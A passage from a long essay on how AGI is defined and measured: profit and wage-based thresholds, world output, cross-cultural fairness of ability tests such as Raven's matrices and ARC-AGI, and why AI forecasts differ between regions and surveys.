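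The profit test was tied to the economy of OpenAI's investors and paying customers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports on Microsoft's plans from early 2023. The test's $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a return on investment than as a level of ability. Profits also depend on local wages. If an AI could replace ten million clerks who each earned $50,000 a year, their employers would save up to $500 billion a year and could pay a lot for the AI. If the clerks each earned $2,000, their employers would save at most $20 billion. The same AI would be much more likely to pass the test in the first case.

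Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use OpenAI's charter as an example of a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit. They object that the charter reduces complex questions to economic metrics. Their description fits the profit test well, but the charter's wording is easier to defend, because whether AI can do most jobs matters to people who have no stake in OpenAI.

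By September 2026, the companies no longer needed a formal verdict on AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Such results would have been among the most relevant evidence under the charter's definition of AGI.

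### The same AI in two economies

Suppose an AI can do all computer-based work better than people can, and no other work. Whether that amounts to "most economically valuable work" depends on the economy and on how one counts. Computer-based work makes up 55% of recorded jobs in an invented office economy and 15% in an invented farm economy. The farm economy also has informal jobs, which are paid but missing from its official records.

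| Kind of job | Number of jobs | Hours a week | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office economy, computer-based | 55 million | 40 | $60,000 |
| Office economy, other | 45 million | 30 | $40,000 |
| Farm economy, computer-based | 45 million | 40 | $12,000 |
| Farm economy, other recorded | 255 million | 50 | $2,000 |
| Farm economy, informal | 150 million | 50 | $1,000 |

People also spend 2 billion hours a week in the office economy and 9 billion in the farm economy cooking, cleaning and caring for relatives without pay. The AI can do none of the informal or unpaid work. The next table shows the share of all work it can do.

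| What one counts | Office economy | Farm economy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| Hours in recorded jobs | 62% | 12% | 22% |
| Wages in recorded jobs | 65% | 51% | 62% |
| Wages, including informal jobs | 65% | 45% | 61% |
| Hours, including informal and unpaid work | 40% | 6% | 11% |

By number of jobs, the AI can do most of the work only in the office economy. By wages, it can do most of the work in both economies, because the farm economy's few computer workers earn six times as much as its other recorded workers. Adding informal wages brings the AI's share of the farm economy's work back below half. By total hours, paid and unpaid, the AI does less than half the work in both economies.

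Karnofsky's detailed definition accepts either a majority of jobs or a majority of wages. If these two economies were the whole world, the AI would qualify because it could do work that earns 62% of recorded wages, though only a quarter of recorded jobs. The condition about cost makes the result depend even more on the office economy. If the AI cost $30,000 a year per job, it would be cheaper than workers in the office economy but far more expensive than workers in the farm economy. It would still qualify, since computer work in the rich office economy alone accounts for 54% of all recorded wages.

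These ways of counting are all valid, but they suit different purposes. Counting by wages matches "economically valuable" most closely and is useful for estimating how much of the money economy AI could disrupt. Counting people is better for estimating how many livelihoods are at risk. The choice wouldn't matter for an AI that could also farm, build, cook and care for children, because it would pass on every count. Forecasts of full automation also avoid the weighting problem, because all of the work is 100% under any weighting.

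Another drawback of using wages is that automation changes them. If competition cut the price of computer-based work in the office economy to a tenth and people bought the same amount, its share of all spending on labour and AI would fall from 65% to about 15%. The AI would then count as doing only a small part of the "economically valuable" work because it had made that work cheap. Karnofsky avoids this by using the jobs and wages of 2016, but that benchmark describes the present less well every year.

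### World output as a common measure

The strongest argument for defining AI by its effects is that this doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Two people can disagree about whether a language model understands anything and still agree that world output doubled in three years. Statisticians in nearly every country estimate output under shared international rules, so world output is closer to a common standard than any exam is. It also includes Malawian farmers, though with little weight, while a test for American graduates leaves them out.

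Economists have to convert countries' output into one currency to add it up. Market exchange rates tend to understate output in poor countries, where a haircut or a bus ride costs less. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by valuing similar goods at similar prices everywhere, which gives poor countries a larger share of the total. Suppose AI raises output by 50% in rich countries and output elsewhere grows by 2%. If rich countries produce 70% of world output at market exchange rates, world output grows by about 36%. If they produce 50% at purchasing power parity, it grows by 26%. A 30% growth threshold would then be met only at market exchange rates. Forecasters can prevent disputes over whether it was met by naming the conversion in advance.

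Work and services without a price are harder to measure. If parents start paying a nursery for care they used to provide themselves, recorded output rises even if the children get the same care. If a free AI tutor teaches a million children to read, recorded output may hardly change until they grow up and earn more. These gaps are likely to be largest where families grow their own food and care for sick relatives themselves, so world output could fail to reflect much of how AI helps or harms the poorest people.

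All the definitions that rely on actual effects are limited by when those effects appear. General-purpose technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after people have developed many other inventions to go with them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite economists who think AI is going through such a delay. They also point out that no single technology clearly caused the Industrial Revolution. Historians may similarly agree that AI transformed the world but disagree about which system did it or when.

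Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore grade AI by its *potential* to cause change, which lets people judge it before the change happens. But judging its potential requires testing it on actual tasks and deciding what level of performance is enough, usually by comparing it with people who do those tasks for a living.

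## Whether any test of ability can be neutral between cultures

A culturally neutral test of ability would remove the need to choose between Japanese exams, American lawyers and the wages of two different economies. Psychologists have tried to build one for almost a century. They have also tested people with very different schooling and ways of life, and the results are some of the best evidence on whether human reference points from one country apply in another.

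### Figures instead of words

Raven's Progressive Matrices, from 1936, and Raymond Cattell's Culture Fair Intelligence Test, from 1949, both use abstract figures, on the theory that this is fairer than testing words and school knowledge, which favour some people. In a simple matrix puzzle, the top row shows one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The test-taker fills the gap by picking three triangles from a set of answers. Cattell hoped such puzzles would measure fluid reasoning with little influence from what people had learned.

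Many researchers still accept that Raven's test is fair across cultures. *Eye-tracking measures of oculomotor speed and control as markers of cognitive ability*, a study of adolescents in Malawi, describes a version of the test as "believed to be a culturally and ethnically fair measurement tool". Others have gone further, arguing that because the test is fair, lower average scores in some ethnic groups must be partly genetic. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, accepts that the differences in scores are real but rejects the assumption of fairness, without which the genetic conclusion doesn't follow.

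Gonthier starts with how people solve the puzzles. Eye-tracking shows that educated test-takers begin at the top left, compare neighbouring figures along the row, then move down. Readers of English, spreadsheets and comics have practised this for years. Someone who has never used a table may not see that the rows and columns mean anything. The test-taker must also treat the exact number and shape of the figures as important. When Waodani adults in Ecuador copied patterns with coloured blocks, they chose the colours arbitrarily, and people in a related study often called their copies "the same" as the original.

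Removing words from a test can even make it less fair. Ugandan students in one study handled verbal tests much as English students did but struggled to copy designs with blocks. An interpreter can translate a verbal question, but nobody explains the convention that a grid has an order. In the most extreme case, some of the Me'en of Ethiopia sniffed, crumpled and tasted the paper on which researchers had printed pictures, but they recognised pictures on coarse cloth.

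Most of these studies concern remote groups, and several are decades old. Far more people now go to school and use screens, so the same tests may favour Western test-takers less than they once did. Practice can help a great deal. Teenagers in Ghana scored fairly close to an English sample on Raven's matrices after spending considerable time getting used to the test. Tests can also favour non-Western test-takers. Zambian children who often made models from wire did much better than English children when the test used wire.

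### Norms that go out of date

*Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* (Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli, 2026) reports that average scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. Some of the largest gains were on Raven's matrices, the kind of test that was supposed to depend least on upbringing. The rise has since slowed or reversed in some rich countries.

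At three points a decade, the Flynn effect amounts to a 15-point rise in IQ scores over fifty years, or one standard deviation. An average adult today would be at about the 84th percentile on norms from fifty years ago. Genes can't have changed that fast, so the cause must be people's surroundings, perhaps longer schooling, better nutrition or more practice with diagrams. Some of the gain may be a real improvement in reasoning, so the Flynn effect doesn't prove that the tests are biased. But it does make a percentile depend on when the reference population took the test, as well as where.

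This matters for the AGI Score, which awards some points for percentiles on Raven's matrices. A machine exactly at the 90th percentile on fifty-year-old norms would be at about the 61st on new ones and would lose a point.

Norms can also fail within a country. Publishers had based the Indian norms for the children's version of Raven's test on 338 private-school pupils, 94% of whose parents had a diploma or degree. About two thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools. When Vogelzang and colleagues compared 1,752 government-school pupils in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna with these norms, 78.5% scored in the bottom tenth. The researchers kept the test and produced new norms for these schools. An AI evaluator who asked for "an Indian baseline" could still get two very different answers, depending on which norms were used.

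### White bears and firewood

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria took a team to Uzbekistan and Kirgizia, where the government was opening schools and collective farms. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes comparing people who had little contact with either, such as illiterate women in remote villages, with people who had taken short courses or were training as teachers. His team talked with people at length in tea houses and around campfires, and slipped in problems that resembled local riddles instead of giving standard tests.

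One of these used drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. Educated people usually set the log aside because the others are tools. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old illiterate peasant, insisted on keeping all four because tools are no use without wood. When he was told that another man had picked only the tools, he supposed the man already had plenty of firewood. People with just a year or two of schooling grouped the objects by category.

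In another problem, about logic, a 37-year-old villager was told that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When asked what colour the bears there were, he wouldn't answer. "We always speak only of what we see," he said, and he suggested asking someone who had been there. Luria found that villagers like him drew sound conclusions about matters they knew from experience. He concluded that schooling and new kinds of work had given other people new ways of thinking.

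In his *Foreword* to the English edition of the results, Cole (1976) was more inclined to think that people already had these ways of thinking and had learned to apply them to the experimenter's problems. The bear puzzle supports this reading. The villager's rule against vouching for things he hadn't seen is sensible, and marking his answer wrong would measure his willingness to reason from a stranger's premises as much as his logic. Telling people that such a puzzle is set in an imaginary world can be enough to get the expected answer. Luria's comparison also can't isolate the effect of schooling, because the people who took courses also had new jobs and social lives, and may have differed from their neighbours beforehand.

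### The machine and the matchboxes

Cole had run his own experiments among the Kpelle, a farming people in Liberia. The clearest, described in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971), tested whether people can combine two things they have learned separately.

The researchers borrowed a metal box from American psychologists who had used it with children. A button on the left panel released a marble, and one on the right panel released a ball bearing. Dropping the correct one into a hole in the middle panel released a small prize. Participants learned each step separately, with the other panels closed. The researchers then opened all three panels and watched whether people would press the correct button and put the object in the hole without unnecessary steps.

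Few Kpelle participants did, whether or not they had been to school. Many pressed both buttons at once. Others sat and waited for instructions, and some were visibly afraid of the machine. Cole and colleagues called the study a model of "how not to do a cross-cultural experiment", because fear, unclear instructions and poor reasoning could all explain the result.

They then built a version with the same logic from familiar objects. One matchbox held a red key and another held a black key. Only one key opened a locked box with a sweet inside. Participants again learned the steps separately before seeing everything together.

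| Equipment | Participants | Solved it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with buttons | Kpelle children and young adults, in five groups | 15–30% |
| Machine with buttons | American third-graders, in earlier studies | About 50% |
| Matchboxes, keys and a locked box | Kpelle schoolchildren and illiterate adults, in three groups | 70–80% |

The first experiment alone would suggest that the Kpelle reason worse than American eight-year-olds, and the second that they reason better. But the new version might instead have been easier because everyone already knew that keys open locks, so people had one less connection to learn. Cole and colleagues checked this by mixing parts of the two versions in seven combinations, which they gave to Kpelle schoolchildren and American first-graders. In both countries the problem was easier when it began with something familiar, such as the matchboxes. A familiar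 final step, the lock and key, made little difference. So the American children, too, had been doing badly partly because the machine was strange.

### Skills that do seem to differ

Replacing unfamiliar test materials with local equivalents does not close every gap in performance between cultures. In another study, Kpelle adults sorted cards by colour, shape or number and then had to sort the same cards in a different way. All of them managed the first sort, but 35% never made a second and 84% never made a third, even with unlimited time and explanations.

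In *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave similar tasks to children in four groups. Executive function means the abilities people use to control their own thinking, such as switching between rules. Almost all British children can switch from sorting by colour to sorting by shape by the age of five. Among children over ten, none of the British children and only one of 41 schooled children from the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, kept to the old rule. Six of 31 Bolivian children with limited schooling did, as did seven of 20 unschooled children from Kunene.

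There was also a large gap in recalling a list of words. Only 7 of the 207 children outside Britain remembered more than four words, compared with 27 of 76 British children, even though the British children were younger on average and everyone had understood the instructions. Kroupin and colleagues think that these are real differences in a skill that children probably learn from living in a society full of schools. They don't think the unschooled children are behind in general. At ten, those children look after livestock and younger siblings, which few British five-year-olds could do. If a psychologist from a herding people tested children in Boston on managing goats, the children would do very badly.

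Schooling also affects some abilities more than others. Cole and colleagues found that a few years of school improved performance on some tasks, but memory for word lists changed markedly only in high-school students, and schooling had no clear effect on learning certain rules. A single correction for "culture" or "education" would therefore be too large for some tests and too small for others.

Niebaum's reply, *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* (2026), reanalysed the same data. Within each group, older children did better, and among the schooled children in Bolivia and Kunene, those with higher scores tended to be better at reading and mathematics. After allowing for years of schooling, 17 of the 18 associations with school results remained positive, though only six were statistically significant. The tasks therefore seem to measure something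 meaningful about individual children, even where comparing group averages would mislead. *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2026) agreed that the abilities could be both universal and culturally specific.

### What people everywhere share

The best-known evidence for a universal structure of ability comes from Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham. They looked for *g*, the general factor of intelligence, outside the West, where it should be hardest to find if it were a Western artefact. They gathered 97 existing sets of test scores from 50,103 people in 31 countries across Latin America, Africa and Asia. RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), a summary by Warne on a test company's website, reports that 71 sets produced a single clear factor and another 23 produced several factors that shared a general factor. A general factor therefore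 appeared in 94 of the 97 sets, and it was about as strong as in Western samples.

The two researchers said they were "astonished at the uniformity of these results", Fradera reported for the British Psychological Society. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found the same pattern in new data from 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

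This is strong evidence against the view that mental tests measure nothing coherent outside the West. But a general factor is only a pattern in correlations. Krakauer notes that researchers have also found one in mice, and that doesn't justify scoring mice and people on the same scale. In an announcement from Utah Valley University, Warne concluded that tests that work well in many cultures are possible in theory, which is a more modest claim than that existing tests do.

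Studies of basic geometry support the same conclusion. In 2006, Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Elizabeth Spelke published a study of the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people, many of whom had little or no schooling and whose language has few words for geometry. Each item showed six images, five of which shared a property such as parallel lines or a right angle, and participants picked the odd one out. The Mundurukú got about two thirds right, compared with the one sixth expected from guessing. American children did about as well, and American adults did better. The Mundurukú struggled mainly with transformations, such as mirror images. So the intuitions are widely shared, but schooled adults still had an advantage on a test designed to need no schooling.

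### Same structure, same unit, same zero

The distinction psychologists make between three levels of measurement invariance explains how Warne and Burningham can be right about the structure of abilities while Gonthier is right about average scores. In the formula for a score, X = α + λξ + ε, each unit of ability ξ adds λ points, and α is the expected score when ξ is zero.

Configural invariance means that the same tests reflect the same abilities in each group. Metric invariance means that λ is also the same, so an extra point stands for the same extra ability. Scalar invariance means that α is the same too, so equal abilities give equal expected scores. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same thing in different units. Celsius and kelvin share a unit but not a zero, so a rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, but 20 °C is warmer than 290 K.

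Suppose people in country A and country B have the same range of abilities, but the test's format is less familiar in B. The table shows the expected scores of three people in each country, ignoring noise.

| Country and level of invariance | Low ability (ξ = −1) | Average (ξ = 0) | High ability (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B, same structure only | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| B, same structure and unit | 30 | 40 | 50 |
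| B, same structure, unit and zero | 40 | 50 | 60 |

In the third row, everyone in B scores 10 points lower than an equally able person in A. Subtracting 10 from everyone's score doesn't change any correlation within B, so a search for a general factor would give the same result as in A. The averages still differ by 10 points, and a machine that scored 45 would be below the average person in A and above the average person in B, even though the two groups are equally able.

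Warne and Burningham's evidence concerns structure, and it shows only that a general factor exists in each sample, not that the narrower abilities fit together in the same way. Niebaum's evidence concerns differences between children in the same group, which stay the same if the whole group's scores are shifted up or down. A claim that a machine has reached the human average in several countries requires the third level of invariance, for which the evidence is poor. Gonthier cites a detailed review of Raven's matrices in African samples, which found that the test reflected the general factor less strongly than in Western samples, that it measured more than one thing, and that there was little support for invariance.

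PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-old pupils, is a more favourable case. Its developers write questions with many countries in mind, check the translations and test every question for differential item functioning. Studies of PISA generally find that many questions work similarly across countries but that full scalar invariance fails. Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen reanalysed the 2006 reading test and found that the relative difficulty of questions varied enough between countries to change some countries' rankings greatly, depending on which questions were counted. Since 2015, PISA's analysts have estimated a question's difficulty separately for countries where it behaves unusually, while the remaining questions are used to place countries on a common scale. This makes large gaps between countries fairly credible, but close rankings much less so. PISA also tests only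 pupils who are in school, so it avoids the comparisons that Luria and Cole found most difficult.

Romero and colleagues, who use PISA questions to try to build a scale for the world's population, say that all attempts at "culture-free" formats "basically failed". That is fair if "culture-free" means giving nobody an advantage. But it doesn't mean that human baselines from different countries always differ by enough to matter. Pupils with ten years of similar schooling and tests are much easier to compare than a British child and an unschooled herder.

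### ARC-AGI and its human testers

The same questions apply to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure general intelligence in machines. According to Krakauer's summary, Chollet objects that on ordinary benchmarks, enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how the left grid was changed to make the right one, then apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be, for instance, that every enclosed space turns yellow.

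Chollet wanted the ARC puzzles to need only "core knowledge", which people are born with or acquire very early: that objects hold together, that agents have goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry. The idea comes largely from developmental psychology, including the work of Spelke, who helped to test the Mundurukú. The results of those tests support the claim that some of this knowledge is universal. But many ARC puzzles involve rotating or reflecting shapes, and the Mundurukú did worst on tasks of that kind. The format also resembles Raven's matrices. Test-takers must know that a grid is a single picture, that the left grid comes before the right one, and that exact numbers and colours matter. People may all have the knowledge a puzzle requires and still differ in how easily they can use it in this format.

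The human testers were a narrow group. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, the organisers tested more than 400 members of the public in San Diego. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the average tester got about 60% right. These results show that some people in southern California can solve each puzzle, but not that the puzzles are easy for people in general.

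AI systems scored a few percent on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%, well above the average human tester. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and the leading models at the time scored below 1%. Companies have since released much stronger models.

Testing a different human population on ARC-AGI-2 would be unlikely to reverse the result. The average person elsewhere would have to score above 85% to beat Gemini, and evidence from Raven's matrices suggests that people with less schooling would score below the San Diego average. The choice of human test-takers matters more when a machine fails. Critics of AI have often treated a low ARC score as a sign that a system lacks general intelligence, because ordinary people find the puzzles manageable. If many capable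 adults without schooling also did badly at first, a low score would be weaker evidence that a person or machine lacks general intelligence. Chollet's defenders could reply that speed of learning is what counts, and that those adults would soon catch on, as the teenagers in Ghana did with Raven's matrices.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ARC-AGI scores between countries, or between people with and without schooling. Cole's method would suit such a comparison. Researchers could give some people the puzzles on a screen and others puzzles with the same rules made from beads or woven cloth, let everyone practise, and see whether the same puzzles remained hard in each place.

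## Whether forecasters in different countries are predicting the same event

Two people who give different years for "human-level AI" may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may have different events in mind. If people in different countries think of different workers or skills when they hear "human-level", their dates could differ even though they expect the same machines. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from surveys of AI researchers.

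### Every task and every job

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group, chosen at random, estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, defined as when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

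The forecast dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every job were 77 years apart. Yet these sound like nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap persisted in later editions of the survey, including the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

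| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The researchers who estimated full automation had first considered specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned jobs. Others may have estimated when employers would replace people, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. The surveys assigned the questions at random, so nationality can't explain the gap.

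Other changes of wording made little difference to the forecasts. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do only "every or almost every task" that people can do, yet its forecast date of 2060 was about the same as in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it.

Under the 2023 definition, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. That example is local, since India largely stopped using juries decades ago, but deleting it would not change what the definition means. The words "more cheaply than human workers" matter more, because whether a machine meets that condition depends on local wages.

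### The gap between Asia and North America

In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The gap between China and the US alone was slightly larger, at 28 years for China and 76 for the US. It remained after Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until researchers thought each event would have a 50% chance of having happened.

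| Machines can do the work of | Asia | North America | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, asked about tasks | 30 | 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Everyone, asked about jobs | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |
| AI researchers | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Surgeons | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Retail salespeople | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Truck drivers | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Respondents from the three regions almost agreed about truck drivers, whose work is easy to picture, and differed most on the two general questions. Different ideas of what "every task" or "every job" includes could explain this. But distant dates also leave more room for disagreement, and Asian and North American answers differed by a larger factor for retail salespeople than for all jobs together. Europeans don't fit a simple East–West pattern, because they gave the latest date of the three groups for truck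 drivers and the earliest for AI researchers. Fewer than a hundred people answered the question about full automation, so each regional figure for it probably comes from about thirty people or fewer.

Regional wage differences can't explain why respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates. If respondents had compared machines with workers in their own region, those who pictured lower Asian wages would have required a cheaper machine and so given later dates. Many of the respondents educated in Asia had also moved abroad, so they may not have been picturing Asian workers.

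By 2023 the gap had narrowed, with respondents educated in Asia expecting high-level machine intelligence 11 years before everyone else. This isn't quite the same comparison, since "everyone else" includes Europeans, who tended to fall between the other two groups in 2016. The form of the question now mattered more than the region. Researchers who named a year for a given probability saw a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for given years saw a 50% chance within 34.

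"Asia" is a crude category that puts graduates of Indian and Chinese universities together. The 2016 survey had so few respondents from Africa, South America, the Middle East and Oceania that it combined them as "other regions". We can therefore learn almost nothing from it about what a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo expected.

### Metaculus and its tests

The forecasting website Metaculus handles vague terms by listing the tests an AI must pass. It has two prominent questions, each with four conditions. One is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the other is about the first "general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy of the second question, with the same criteria, on a prediction market.

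| Question | Condition | Local tie |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test like that of the Loebner Silver Prize | A contest held in English |
| Weakly general | Get 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | English sentences |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | American exam and norms |
| Weakly general | Explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | None that matters |
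| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges | No language named |
| General | Assemble a model Ferrari from instructions | None that matters |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | English, with much American content |
| General | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems | English instructions |

Five of the eight conditions use English-language tests, and two of those, the SAT and MMLU, are also distinctly American. An AI that knew everything except American law could fail the MMLU condition. But the Turing tests and the model car are probably harder to pass. The SAT condition also limits how many past papers a system may have trained on, and compliance is hard to check for a model trained on much of the web. Replacing the SAT with India's JEE would probably change the forecast very little.

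In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The American tests make these questions parochial, but anyone who has read the rules is predicting the same event, whatever country they live in. Some judgment remains because, according to Manifold's copy, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can decide that a system has qualified.

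The AI Impacts milestones have the same advantage. In 2016 they included producing a US Top 40 song, writing a *New York Times* best-seller, winning the World Series of Poker, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest. These are all American institutions, but a researcher in Beijing can look them up.

### What recent forecasts are about

Forecasts by named people usually have looser terms. In November 2026 Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. A month earlier, his fellow Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has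 proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which neither the typical person nor most physicists could do.

In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, Lee (2026) criticises the prediction "AGI 2027" in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* because it comes with no definition. Benaich scored the previous year's ten predictions in the report, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition, readers can't tell what would make "AGI 2027" wrong.

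Lee reports that LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI more specifically, as beating the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert expects this by 2050. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The forecast therefore depends partly on how easily those experts change their minds.

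| Forecaster | Event | Human comparison | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Typical people | 65% before 2028 |
| Nathan Benaich | AGI | None given | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Engineers at the leading AI company | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | AGI | The top 10% of experts | Median 2050 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Everyone who works | Median 2040 |

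*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the AI Futures Project's "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Whether an AI meets this definition depends on the staff and finances of a single company. A software firm in Hyderabad, with lower wages and different work, might at that point still prefer to keep its engineers and give up the AI.

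The forecasts would still differ even if everyone adopted one definition. Erdil, who gave the 2040 median in a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, expects full automation ten years before the median LEAP expert expects AGI, although full automation is harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that Erdil and Lifland differ mainly over what benchmark scores imply about AI's wider abilities, and much less over how fast the scores will rise.

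Even the name of a survey question can mislead readers about what was forecast. Epoch AI reports that a group of forecasters gave a median of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' sense, which apparently includes physical tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same median for what appears to be the same survey, but says the forecast was about every *cognitive* task. Including physical tasks such as bricklaying could easily change the date by years.

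Experts can still disagree about events that are defined without comparison to humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 LEAP survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at around 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. A proof means the same thing in every country, so they disagreed about AI rather than about what counts as a solution.

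### Chinese forecasts and the word "AGI"

For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 survey responses in China in 2021, partly by sharing the questionnaire on WeChat. Fewer than a third of the participants worked in AI. The most popular date for "strong AI" was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese respondents expected it somewhat later than people surveyed abroad. In the 2016 results, by contrast, Chinese-educated researchers expected human-level machines much earlier than the Americans did.

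The comparison behind that conclusion is weak. About 89% of the Chinese participants chose some date, including "after 2120". Zeng and Sun compare this with a foreign survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave 2109 as the year by which human-level machines would be 90% likely. The 89% is a share of participants, while Walsh's 90% is a level of confidence, so the two figures don't show which group expected AI later.

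The two surveys of Chinese respondents also asked about different things. Zeng and Sun define AGI as AI that can do everything humans can, and "strong AI" as a category that includes both AGI and superintelligence. Some participants said that strong AI was impossible because machines can't have consciousness or emotions, though the definition requires neither. Instead of the survey's definition, they may have had in mind the American philosopher John Searle's older use of "strong AI" for a machine that really has a mind.

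The survey also asked 63 participants with academic honours which animal's level AI could reach by 2030 in adapting to its surroundings. About 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat and 5% the human. This scale avoids the need to choose which human to compare AI with, and a fruit fly is the same animal in every country, although it isn't obvious what it would mean for an AI to match one.

Translation adds another ambiguity. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means roughly "general-use artificial intelligence", and people also use it for the general-purpose AI models that companies already sell. A Chinese official who promises to develop 通用人工智能 could therefore mean a machine that matches humans at everything or a more versatile chatbot. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) devotes a section to whether "AGI" or "general AI" is the better English name,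 and uses "general AI" in its headings. Lee keeps "AGI" in Latin letters in the Korean text, which avoids choosing a translation but leaves the definition just as open.

### Separating the explanations

A gap between countries could have at least five causes: the people sampled, optimism, information, translation and the reference point.

The evidence for sampling is the strongest. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that the conference they attended significantly affected every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected it soonest. An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median date of 2040 among people at an AGI conference and 2050 among members of a Greek AI association. If Chinese and American samples contain different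 proportions of AGI enthusiasts, their forecasts will differ.

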